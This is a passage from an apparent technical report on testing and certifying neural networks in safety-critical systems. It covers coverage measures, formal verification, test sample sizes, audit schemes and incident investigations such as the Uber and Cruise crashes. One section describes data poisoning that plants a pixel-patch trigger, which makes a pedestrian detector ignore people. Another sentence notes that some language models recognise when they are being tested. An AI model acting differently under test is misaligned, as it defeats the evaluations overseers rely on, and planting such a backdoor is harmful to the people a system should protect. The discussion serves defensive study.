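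Newer measures have not settled the matter. One of the best regarded, NLC (2023), is based on how much the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when testers add tests. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the tests now produce more distinct outputs. NLC's inventors therefore ignore any test that lowers the score, but the score then varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

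Kim and colleagues also defend coverage by noting that a test set of only odd cases may find many faults but cover little, so it is unfair to expect coverage to track fault-finding closely. Coverage might still help testers notice that their inputs are too similar.

Results for language models suggest that coverage plays a modest role in finding errors. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied seven coverage measures to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In most of the 33 configurations, coverage rose as the tests became more diverse. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that the measures mostly respond to novelty. Using coverage to guide the search produced slightly more adversarial examples. The paper gives the increase as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another,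 and both are small for the computing required.

A certifier should therefore not accept high neuron coverage as evidence that few faults remain. Low coverage is also hard to act on, because usually nobody can say what an unreached neuron is for.

### Formal verification

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tried. It can't prove that a network recognises pedestrians, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Khlaaf and Ryan point out in *Verification of the learned model* that formal methods traditionally assume a system's functional properties follow from how people designed it, which isn't true of learned systems as a whole. Engineers instead prove narrower statements. The most common is local robustness, which means the network gives the same, correct answer for every image within a small distance of a given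 one.

One basic technique pushes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Part of a toy network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang shows how this works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and its neurons replace negative numbers with zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU):

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂).

Suppose y must never exceed 7. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y can be at most 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. That isn't good enough. The bound is too high because z₁ and z₂ can't both equal 2 for the same input. The tool can split the problem in two:

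- If x₂ is at least 0, then z₂ is at most 1, and y is at most 2 + 3 = 5.
- If x₂ is at most 0, then z₁ is at most 1, and y is at most 1 + 6 = 7.

The two cases together cover every possible input, so the requirement holds. Current tools use tighter bounds, but large networks may need so many splits that the tool runs out of time.

#### Reluplex and the collision avoidance networks

Guy Katz and colleagues published the best-known early tool, Reluplex, in 2017. They tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Each network had 300 neurons in six layers. It took five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and produced a score for each of five possible instructions. The researchers wrote ten properties to check. For example, the network should never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

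Nobody could check all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of the neurons' two cases one by one. Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. It allowed neurons' values to violate the ReLU rule temporarily, corrected them one at a time, and split a neuron into its two cases only when corrections kept failing. Many neurons never needed splitting, but verification still took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish.

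Cheng and colleagues had similar trouble in the same year with their networks for predicting highway motion. Finding the highest sideways speed took five seconds for a network with four layers of ten neurons and 3.7 hours for one with 50 neurons per layer. With 60 per layer, the tool ran out of time, but it could still prove in about three hours that the speed never exceeded 3 metres per second. Proving that a limit holds can be easier than finding the exact maximum, so it can help to write requirements as limits.

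#### What tools could verify in 2026

The 2026 competition included thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), either by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. The table shows its results on six sets of questions.

| Network's task | Weights per network | Time limit per question | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
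| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | about 6 minutes on average | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifying images (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying images (100 categories) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
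| Classifying images (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Checking the collision avoidance networks once took days but is now routine. Three tools answered all 186 questions, several of them in about two seconds. When a tool disproves a property, it produces a specific input that violates the property, which engineers can replay as an ordinary test.

Network size is no longer the main obstacle. The tool handled a network with 138 million weights but failed on many questions about transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some questions about the large network allow only one pixel to change, whereas those about the transformers let every pixel change slightly. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. But the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set, had filtered out nearly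 every question with a known violation, so the set is poor at exposing false proofs. ACT also gave wrong answers on two other sets.

The regions in these proofs are often tiny. In one set about indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. A maintenance worker who refits a camera one centimetre lower moves it a thousand times further. The best tools proved 93 of the set's 100 statements and disproved six.

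Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer robust for 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The second network was wrong on about four images in ten, which makes it useless as a bus's perception system, however robust its correct answers are.

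A promising alternative uses a second network, which generates images, to describe realistic changes. One set of 60 statements to check concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen ranges. Several tools proved 59 of the statements and disproved the other. The results apply to a real taxiway only to the extent that the generator imitates one well, a weakness this method shares with simulation.

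The tools can be wrong too. In the main track, one gave 94 incorrect answers and another gave 58. The winner gave one, and Vibecheck, which finished second, gave none. Vibecheck's makers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent. Many tools analyse networks as if they used exact arithmetic, but real computers round, so an output very close to a limit can fall on the wrong side in use. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check. This would help certification because an assessor could examine a small checker instead of trusting a large, fast-changing tool.

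### Estimating hidden errors by planting some

In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, proposed a way to estimate how many errors testers have missed. Someone secretly plants known errors, and the testers look for errors as usual.

Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in the bus's code and labels. The testers find 16 of them, or 80%, as well as 40 real ones. If they also found 80% of the real errors, the total number of real errors was

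40 / 0.8 = 50,

so about ten are still hidden. With only 20 planted errors the estimate is rough, and luck alone could put the true number anywhere from about two to about 31.

A bigger problem is that the planted errors may be easier to find than the real ones. Suppose 45 of the real errors were about as obvious as the planted ones, and the testers found 36 of those. Another 40 were subtle, and the testers found only four. They have again found 40 real errors, so the estimate is still that ten remain, but the actual number is 45 (nine obvious and 36 subtle).

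Planted label errors are likely to be easier to find than real ones. A colleague who swaps labels at random will label a lorry as a pedestrian, which anybody can see is wrong. The real errors may come from an ambiguous instruction that the testers read the same way the labellers did. Planted errors can also be harder to find than real ones. The competition's designers deliberately made the violations in its set of hidden failing inputs hard to find, so a tool's score there may understate how well it finds ordinary violations.

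Planted errors give a better estimate if they resemble real errors that escaped earlier tests. The bus company could take mistakes that went unnoticed for months, recreate them in a new version and see how many the testers catch. Afterwards it has to remove all the planted errors, including any the testers missed.

Planting errors works for code and labels because people can count the errors in them. It is much less clear what would count as one error in a set of weights.

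### Errors that ordinary tests are unlikely to reach

Some errors stay hidden because the input that triggers them is extremely rare. Suppose someone at a labelling company adds a patch of five by five black or white pixels to the corner of several hundred training images and removes the pedestrians from those images' labels. The network learns to ignore pedestrians whenever the patch is present. It behaves normally on test images without the patch, so its test score barely changes.

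There are 2²⁵ possible patches of this size, about 34 million. Even in the right corner, a tester who tried a million different patches would have about a 3% chance of hitting the exact pattern. The odds are better in practice because a network will often react to similar patterns too. Testers can also use gradients to look for one small patch that makes the network miss pedestrians in many different images. Formal verification could in principle cover every pattern in that corner, but somebody has to suspect the corner first. The usual robustness proofs don't cover the patch, because they allow only slight changes to each pixel and the patch changes a few pixels a lot. Finding the altered images in the training data may well be easier than finding the trigger in the network.

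A trigger can be accidental. For example, a network might fail only when low sunlight reflects off a wet tram rail at a particular angle. Some language models raise a related problem because they can recognise that they are being tested.

Other errors are common in use but absent from the tests, because the training and test data share a flaw. Suppose the bus company filmed most of its pedestrians at zebra crossings, and the network learned to rely partly on the white stripes. Machine learning researchers call this a shortcut. The network finds 99% of pedestrians on crossings and 60% elsewhere. In both the training and the test data, 95% of pedestrians are on crossings, so the network finds

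0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 97%

of the pedestrians in the test. On a new route where only 30% of pedestrians use crossings, it finds

0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 72%.

Adding test images from the same drives would only measure the 97% more precisely.

If a network relies on crossing stripes to detect pedestrians, testers can expose this shortcut with images of pedestrians away from crossings. They can also run a metamorphic test, digitally removing the stripes and checking that the network still finds the same people. Both methods require somebody to suspect that the network relies on the stripes. Otherwise, the best chance of finding the shortcut is to use test data that other people collected with different cameras in other towns and labelled from their own instructions. Even this data may contain the same flaw as the training data if both teams bought images from the same supplier.

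## How much testing would support the claim?

The bus company can't use a search for failing inputs to estimate how often its network fails on the road, because the testers picked those inputs for being difficult or strange. To support a claim about frequency, testers need a random sample of the situations the network will encounter in use. They can calculate in advance how large that sample must be.

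### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the bus company wants to claim that its system misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. If the true probability of a miss is p, the system passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad system can pass by luck, so the company has to run enough tests to make that unlikely. For a confidence of C, a system that fails with probability p should pass at most 1 − C of the time:

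(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and C = 0.95, the formula gives 2,994.2, so the company needs 2,995 tests without a miss. When p is small, 3/p is a good approximation at 95% confidence.

The 95% confidence means only that a system exactly at the limit would pass 5% of the time, not that a system that passes has a 95% probability of being good enough. A system that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 is ten times better than required, but it still has about a 26% chance of failing the test by missing at least one in 2,995 tries.

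A plan that tolerates one miss takes about 4,740 tests, and the company must choose it before testing starts. If the company switches to this longer plan only after a miss, a system at the limit will pass about 8% of the time instead of 5%. If engineers fix the cause of the miss, they have a new system and must restart the tests unless they can show that the fix did no harm elsewhere.

For the airliner target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the same formula gives a required test length of about three billion hours without a failure. Flying day and night, one aircraft would take about 340,000 years to complete the test, and 10,000 aircraft would take about 34 years.

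### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

The airliner target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a system which just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, looked for a way around the testing problem and found none. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), they first considered reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from how much it has improved as programmers removed bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the program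 would meet a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear.

They then considered a redundant system in which three versions of a program vote once a second and each fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the vote gives a wrong result about once in 100 million hours. If they aren't, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Testing can't establish whether the failures are independent at the required level, because shared failures could be a thousand times more common than they would be if failures were independent and still not show up in a century of testing.

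Faster testing helps only some systems. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives 1.3 years of testing. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. Computers have since made very long simulated tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, point out that doubts about whether the simulator and the program that judges each answer are correct then matter more. A billion simulated hours provide little assurance if there is a 1% chance that the judging program overlooks the dangerous failures.

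Littlewood and Strigini's original paper also gives a simple way to judge a record with no failures. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50:50 chance of getting through the next 1,000. To expect a billion hours without a failure, the observer must have already seen a billion or have other strong reasons to expect them.

Some people concluded that aviation was right to certify software by its development process, since nobody can measure the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini disagree. They would rather have authorities admit that confidence is limited, and then either openly set a less demanding target or refuse to deploy the system. Their position seems more honest, because following a process doesn't make the missing measurement unnecessary.

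### How far must a driverless car drive?

Human drivers have fatal crashes far more often than airliners suffer catastrophic failures, so a safety claim about cars needs less testing to support it. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support different claims at 95% confidence.

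| Claim | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate lies within 20% of the estimate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row applies the zero-failure rule again. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and would have to drive for longer if there were even one death. The other rows allow for failures.

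Even these figures are optimistic, because they were calculated as if the human death rate were known and fixed. The rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, largely because cars improved. A driverless car that was as safe as human drivers when its test began might be less safe than them by the end.

### What Waymo's 271 million miles support

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its crash rates imply about 182 crashes with a reported injury over that distance, compared with about 1,023 for average human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers.

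This is strong evidence about injuries, because the difference is too large to be chance. The mileage is much less informative about deaths, even though it nearly equals Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would result in about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just support a claim to match that rate.

Driving such distances no longer takes decades. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's fleet had driven over 220 million miles through March, which means it added roughly 50 million in three months. But the fleet drove those miles while carrying the public, and a certificate has to come before the first passenger. Waymo describes the data as retrospective and uses a safety case to decide whether the system is ready.

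The zero-failure calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, as the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini stressed in a mailing-list discussion quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Suppose a new software version has driven 10 million miles without a death. That record alone supports only a claim of fewer than 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate. Miles from older versions still provide some evidence, since most updates change little, but how much depends on an engineering argument that the update didn't make anything worse.

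Routes matter because the improvement over human drivers differs between kinds of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer vehicle-to-vehicle injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, which have no ordinary intersections, so the 82% overall reduction in injury crashes is weak evidence of how safely Waymo drives on them.

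The choice of comparison also changes the result. The human benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Comparing Waymo's overall rate with the Phoenix benchmark alone would give a reduction of about 66%. Waymo's method is fairer. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched vehicle type, road type and location, and the current figures also adjust for where in each city the taxis drive most.

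Waymo's injury benchmark is corrected for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The analysis also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. For example, it leaves out a crash in which a Waymo taxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other.

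### Using engineering evidence to shorten the test

The zero-failure rule takes no account of anything the company knows before testing begins. Bayesian inference starts with a degree of belief and updates it with the test results, so good engineering evidence can reduce the number of tests needed. But an ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail.

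Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who makes only one or two limited statements, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000." The method then uses the distribution of belief that gives the least favourable answer while still fitting those statements. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes this method for neural networks.

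Suppose the bus company needs 95% confidence that its system misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000, and an assessor makes the statement above. In the worst case, there is an 80% probability that the system misses exactly one in 10,000, and a 20% probability that it misses just over one in 1,000. After n tests without a miss, the confidence that it meets the requirement is

0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ).

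This reaches 95% at 1,731 tests. Other starting beliefs give very different numbers.

| Confidence before testing that the system misses at most 1 in 10,000 | Tests needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The first row exceeds the 2,995 tests required by the zero-failure rule because the Bayesian calculation answers the harder question of how probable it is that this system meets the limit. In the last row, the assessor is already confident enough, so the company doesn't have to test.

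The method's reliance on the assessor's stated confidence is also its weakness. If the assessor claims 90% confidence when the engineering evidence justifies only 50%, the company will stop after 830 tests, when the combined evidence justifies only 68% confidence. The calculation makes conservative assumptions about everything the assessor leaves unstated, but it assumes that the stated confidence is justified.

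A company might try to justify the 90% by pointing to its record with similar projects. Littlewood and Strigini show that, with no prior knowledge, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed, so eight successes would give 90%. But here a "success" is a system that misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and showing that for a single earlier system would take about 30,000 tests without a miss. The eight projects would also have to resemble the new one, and there is no accepted measure of similarity.

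Zhao and colleagues want to base the starting belief on the whole development process, including formal verification and how developers built and trained the network. This is sensible, but converting a proof about small pixel changes into a probability of missing pedestrians takes a lot of judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe that more evidence should increase confidence but will rarely remove doubt completely. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence on how well recommended software practices work.

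The method also doesn't make testing practical for an airliner. Even if an assessor were already 90% confident that the failure rate was at most one in ten billion hours, it would still take 830 million hours of testing to reach 95% confidence that the rate was at most one in a billion hours.

### Bounds within a stated range of disturbances

In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl propose certifying networks against a limit on failure probability. An authority first sets that limit and the range of disturbances the system has to tolerate, such as glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise. The developer then shows by sampling that the network's failure probability stays below the limit within that range.

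The sampling uses two existing tools. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) takes one image, makes many randomly disturbed copies and runs the network on them. For each copy, it records the network's highest score for a wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, transforming them if necessary, and uses that distribution to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. gRoMA repeats this for a random set of images from one category, such as pedestrians, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

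An outside assessor can do this testing without seeing the weights. Levy and Perl report that, for small networks used in aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of an exact calculation and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

Their example of an emergency braking system sets the limit at one failure in a billion operating hours, and it's here that the proposal runs into trouble. The example explains the procedure but contains no measurements. gRoMA calculates its margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any scores between 0 and 1 but makes no use of the fact that failures are rare. Even if the limit were one in a billion per image, a margin that small at 99% confidence would take

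ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

images. At a billion images a second, that is 73 years. A limit of 1% would need a margin no larger than 1%, or about 23,000 images, which is feasible.

The assumption of a bell curve is a second problem. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, but 1,000 disturbed copies rarely reach much beyond three, so a good fit in the middle doesn't show that the curve is right that far out. Butler and Finelli warned about this kind of extrapolation. When a language model's inputs were disturbed with random typing errors, the scores often failed the check. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, which is accurate enough for everyday purposes, but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

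gRoMA also starts only from images that the network classified correctly. It would leave out the 40% of wheelchair users whom the bus's network missed and measure how stable the network is on the other 60%, so the certificate would need a separate limit on ordinary misses.

### TÜV AUSTRIA's audit catalogue

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has been developing its audit catalogue with researchers in Linz since 2019. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, which covered only low-risk systems that learn from labelled examples. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version, which also covers software security, ethics and data protection.

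The certification has three central requirements. The developer must define where the system will be used, including a method for drawing random samples from that domain, and set minimum performance requirements based on the risks. A statistical test on newly drawn, independent samples must then show that the system meets those minimums. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the test produces direct evidence about the product.

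The way test cases are sampled can determine the result. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. On a simple random sample, the system can reach 80% accuracy while getting every red part wrong. With equal numbers of each colour, the same system would score 50%. For the driverless bus, testing with equal numbers of wheelchair users and other pedestrians would quickly reveal the 40% miss rate.

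This kind of test is practical for modest claims. To show that a scratch detector is right more than 99.5% of the time, the zero-failure rule requires 598 independent parts without a mistake. Yet Schweighofer and colleagues list test sets too small for confident conclusions among their typical audit findings. They also list operating conditions that developers simulated with image filters instead of photographing, and a system meant for all of Europe whose training and test data came only from German-speaking countries.

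The certificate has no official status under the AI Act and isn't part of an accredited scheme. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that other auditors can't use the catalogue because TÜV AUSTRIA hasn't published it in full. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), which sets out the catalogue's principles, reports that implementing and documenting them pushed even advanced developers to their limits.

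### Similar samples and changed routes

Both proposals depend on independent samples. Suppose the bus company tests its network on 3,000 pedestrians and finds no misses, but all the images come from 100 drives. Images from the same drive share the weather, the light and any dirt on the lens. In the worst case, the network either detects every pedestrian on a drive or misses them all. The company then has only 100 independent tests, which support a claim that the miss rate is below 3%, rather than below 0.1%.

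An auditor who follows TÜV AUSTRIA's approach should catch this by comparing the images with the sampling recipe. The remedy is expensive, since it might mean using one pedestrian from each of 3,000 drives. gRoMA also needs independent images. Making 1,000 noisy copies of each picture doesn't help, because every copy shows the same person in the same street as the original.

A changed route is harder to deal with. The network that relied on zebra crossing stripes found 97% of pedestrians on the old routes but only 72% on a new one, where fewer people were on crossings. TÜV AUSTRIA's test would correctly measure the 97%, and the certificate would cover only the old routes. If the testers had recorded results separately for people on and off crossings, the company could calculate the 72% before the first bus ran on the new route. RoMA would probably not reveal the problem, because glare and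 sensor noise leave the stripes in place.

Separate results don't help with conditions absent from the test, such as the first snow. Levy and Perl accept that their certified limit no longer holds if conditions move outside the stated range, and suggest adding a runtime monitor. Schweighofer and colleagues require continuous monitoring of performance in use, so both proposals rely on somebody noticing the change.

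Updates increase the amount of testing needed. If the bus company released new software every month and repeated the full test each time, it would need almost 36,000 new, independent pedestrians a year. It could test fewer by arguing that each update changed very little, but the assessor would then have to decide how much weight to give that argument.

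## How does certification driven by past incidents work?

In incident-driven certification, someone reports an incident, investigators work out why it happened, and an authority turns their explanation into a requirement for every similar system and enforces it. Aviation has the most experience with this process.

### The cycle in aviation

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried TCAS, the collision avoidance system that ACAS X is meant to replace. TCAS issued an instruction to descend to one crew and an instruction to climb to the other, in a Tupolev. But an air traffic controller had just told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed the controller's instruction.

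Nobody could overlook such an accident, but aviation also collects reports of less serious events, called incidents. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) illustrates the difference with a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew puts it out without being hurt and an accident if it burns them.

Investigators then look for the causes of the accident. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), their sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and the courts assign any blame. German investigators published their report on Überlingen in 2004. The immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew acted against TCAS. The underlying causes were that the controller's employer tolerated having one person on duty at night, which left him working alone, and that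 the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

The lesson then has to be general enough for other crews to use, such as that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, rather than just that the Tupolev should have climbed. ICAO made this clear in its rules in November 2003. Engineers also concluded that if one aircraft does the opposite of what TCAS advised, the software should be able to reverse its instruction to the other. They built this into a new version, which European law required on new airliners from March 2012 and on older ones by December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. For urgent problems, authorities can issue an airworthiness directive, which forbids an aircraft to fly unless its operator carries out a specified repair or check in time.

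The same conflict between a controller and TCAS had nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001, and about 100 people were hurt when one of the pilots dived to avoid the other plane. On 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision, Japanese investigators recommended that TCAS take precedence.

Incidents can also lead to requirements for people. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) gives the example of ICAO's language tests, in which pilots and controllers who work on international flights generally have to reach level 4 on a six-level scale.

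McGregor reports that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970 and credits this partly to the habit of studying failures. Engines, navigation and training improved over the same period, so it is hard to say how much that habit contributed.

### What exists for AI

McGregor founded the AI Incident Database to give AI developers a similar memory. It is a public collection of press and other reports, grouped by event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, define its three main categories:

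- An **incident** is "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated".
- An **issue** is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected. Research showing that stickers on a stop sign can fool a network is an issue until somebody exploits it on a road.
- A **variant** is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database.

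The word "alleged" matters, because the editors index what others have reported and do not investigate accidents themselves.

Engineers can turn recorded incidents into tests. In one incident, a Chinese camera system publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after detecting her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus. McGregor concludes that safety tests for self-driving cars must include such images. The driverless bus company could add posters of people at bus shelters to its own tests.

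Relevant entries are hard to find. Searching by the maker's name returns every incident involving a popular model, relevant or not, and misses similar failures of other models. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a method from Trustible, a company that sponsors the database and employs Kornilova. For each incident, a language model writes the statement of purpose that somebody might have written before deployment, such as "carry passengers on a fixed city route without a driver". The model also reduces a company's description of its planned system to the same kind of statement. Software then converts each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for the closest matches. Kornilova and colleagues give no figures for how often the matches are useful, and they warn that the language model may misstate a system's purpose.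 Developers are also free to ignore what the search finds.

Legal reporting duties are stricter about who must report, but narrower about what.

| | AI Incident Database | US crash reporting order | EU AI Act, serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Providers of high-risk systems |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Crashes | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law |
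| Near misses | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline | None | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for some others | Normally 15 days, ten after a death, two for the most widespread cases |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety, issued its crash-reporting order in 2021 and relaxed the deadlines in 2025. A crash report can lead directly to an investigation. After a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, NHTSA opened a case covering about 3,000 vehicles, and its *ODI Resume* (2026) lists a report under the order as the reason. A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must also tell NHTSA and fix them, which counts as a recall even if the fix is a remote software update.

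The AI Act requires providers to investigate serious incidents. Until they have informed the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. These duties apply to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect before December 2027 because the high-risk rules have been postponed. Cars and aircraft have their own EU rules.

### Tempe, 2018: the Uber test car

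On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person employed to supervise the car was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour, so she was about 110 metres away, and full braking would have stopped it in under 30 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It was also not designed to handle pedestrians who cross the road outside a crossing. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds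 before impact, then waited for one second because Uber's engineers had added a delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. By a rough calculation that ignores the brakes' own delay, full braking throughout those 1.2 seconds would have cut this to about 17 miles per hour.

The NTSB's 2019 report gave the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of the people supervising the cars, and its failure to counter the inattention that develops when people monitor a system that usually works. The NTSB attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or safety management system. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the crews, but managers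 rarely checked the recordings.

Nearly all of these problems existed before the car set out. A track test with a person pushing a bicycle across the road would very likely have revealed the classification problem. Roughly three quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen away from intersections, so it was a reasonable test to ask for even without hindsight. The one-second delay was a deliberate choice that the company would have had to justify in a safety case. An auditor who asked for the previous month's recordings of the supervisors could have found the problem with supervision in an afternoon.

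Uber removed the delay, went back to two people per car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on during tests and began setting up a safety management system. Beyond Uber, the cycle mostly stopped at recommendations. The NTSB can't make rules, and NHTSA did not follow the NTSB's recommendation to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. NHTSA's 2021 order requires companies to report crashes, which is useful only after a crash has happened.

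### San Francisco, 2023: the Cruise taxi

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

Engineers hired to examine the crash found that the software had mistaken it for a side impact, after which it was programmed to move out of traffic. That is normally sensible, so the error was a latent one in the fallback, and driving more test miles would probably not have exposed it. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a human driver, which gives a 5% to 39% chance of encountering at least one. Someone doing a hazard analysis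 could have asked, without any test miles, what would happen if a person were under the car when it pulled over, and could have checked the answer with a dummy.

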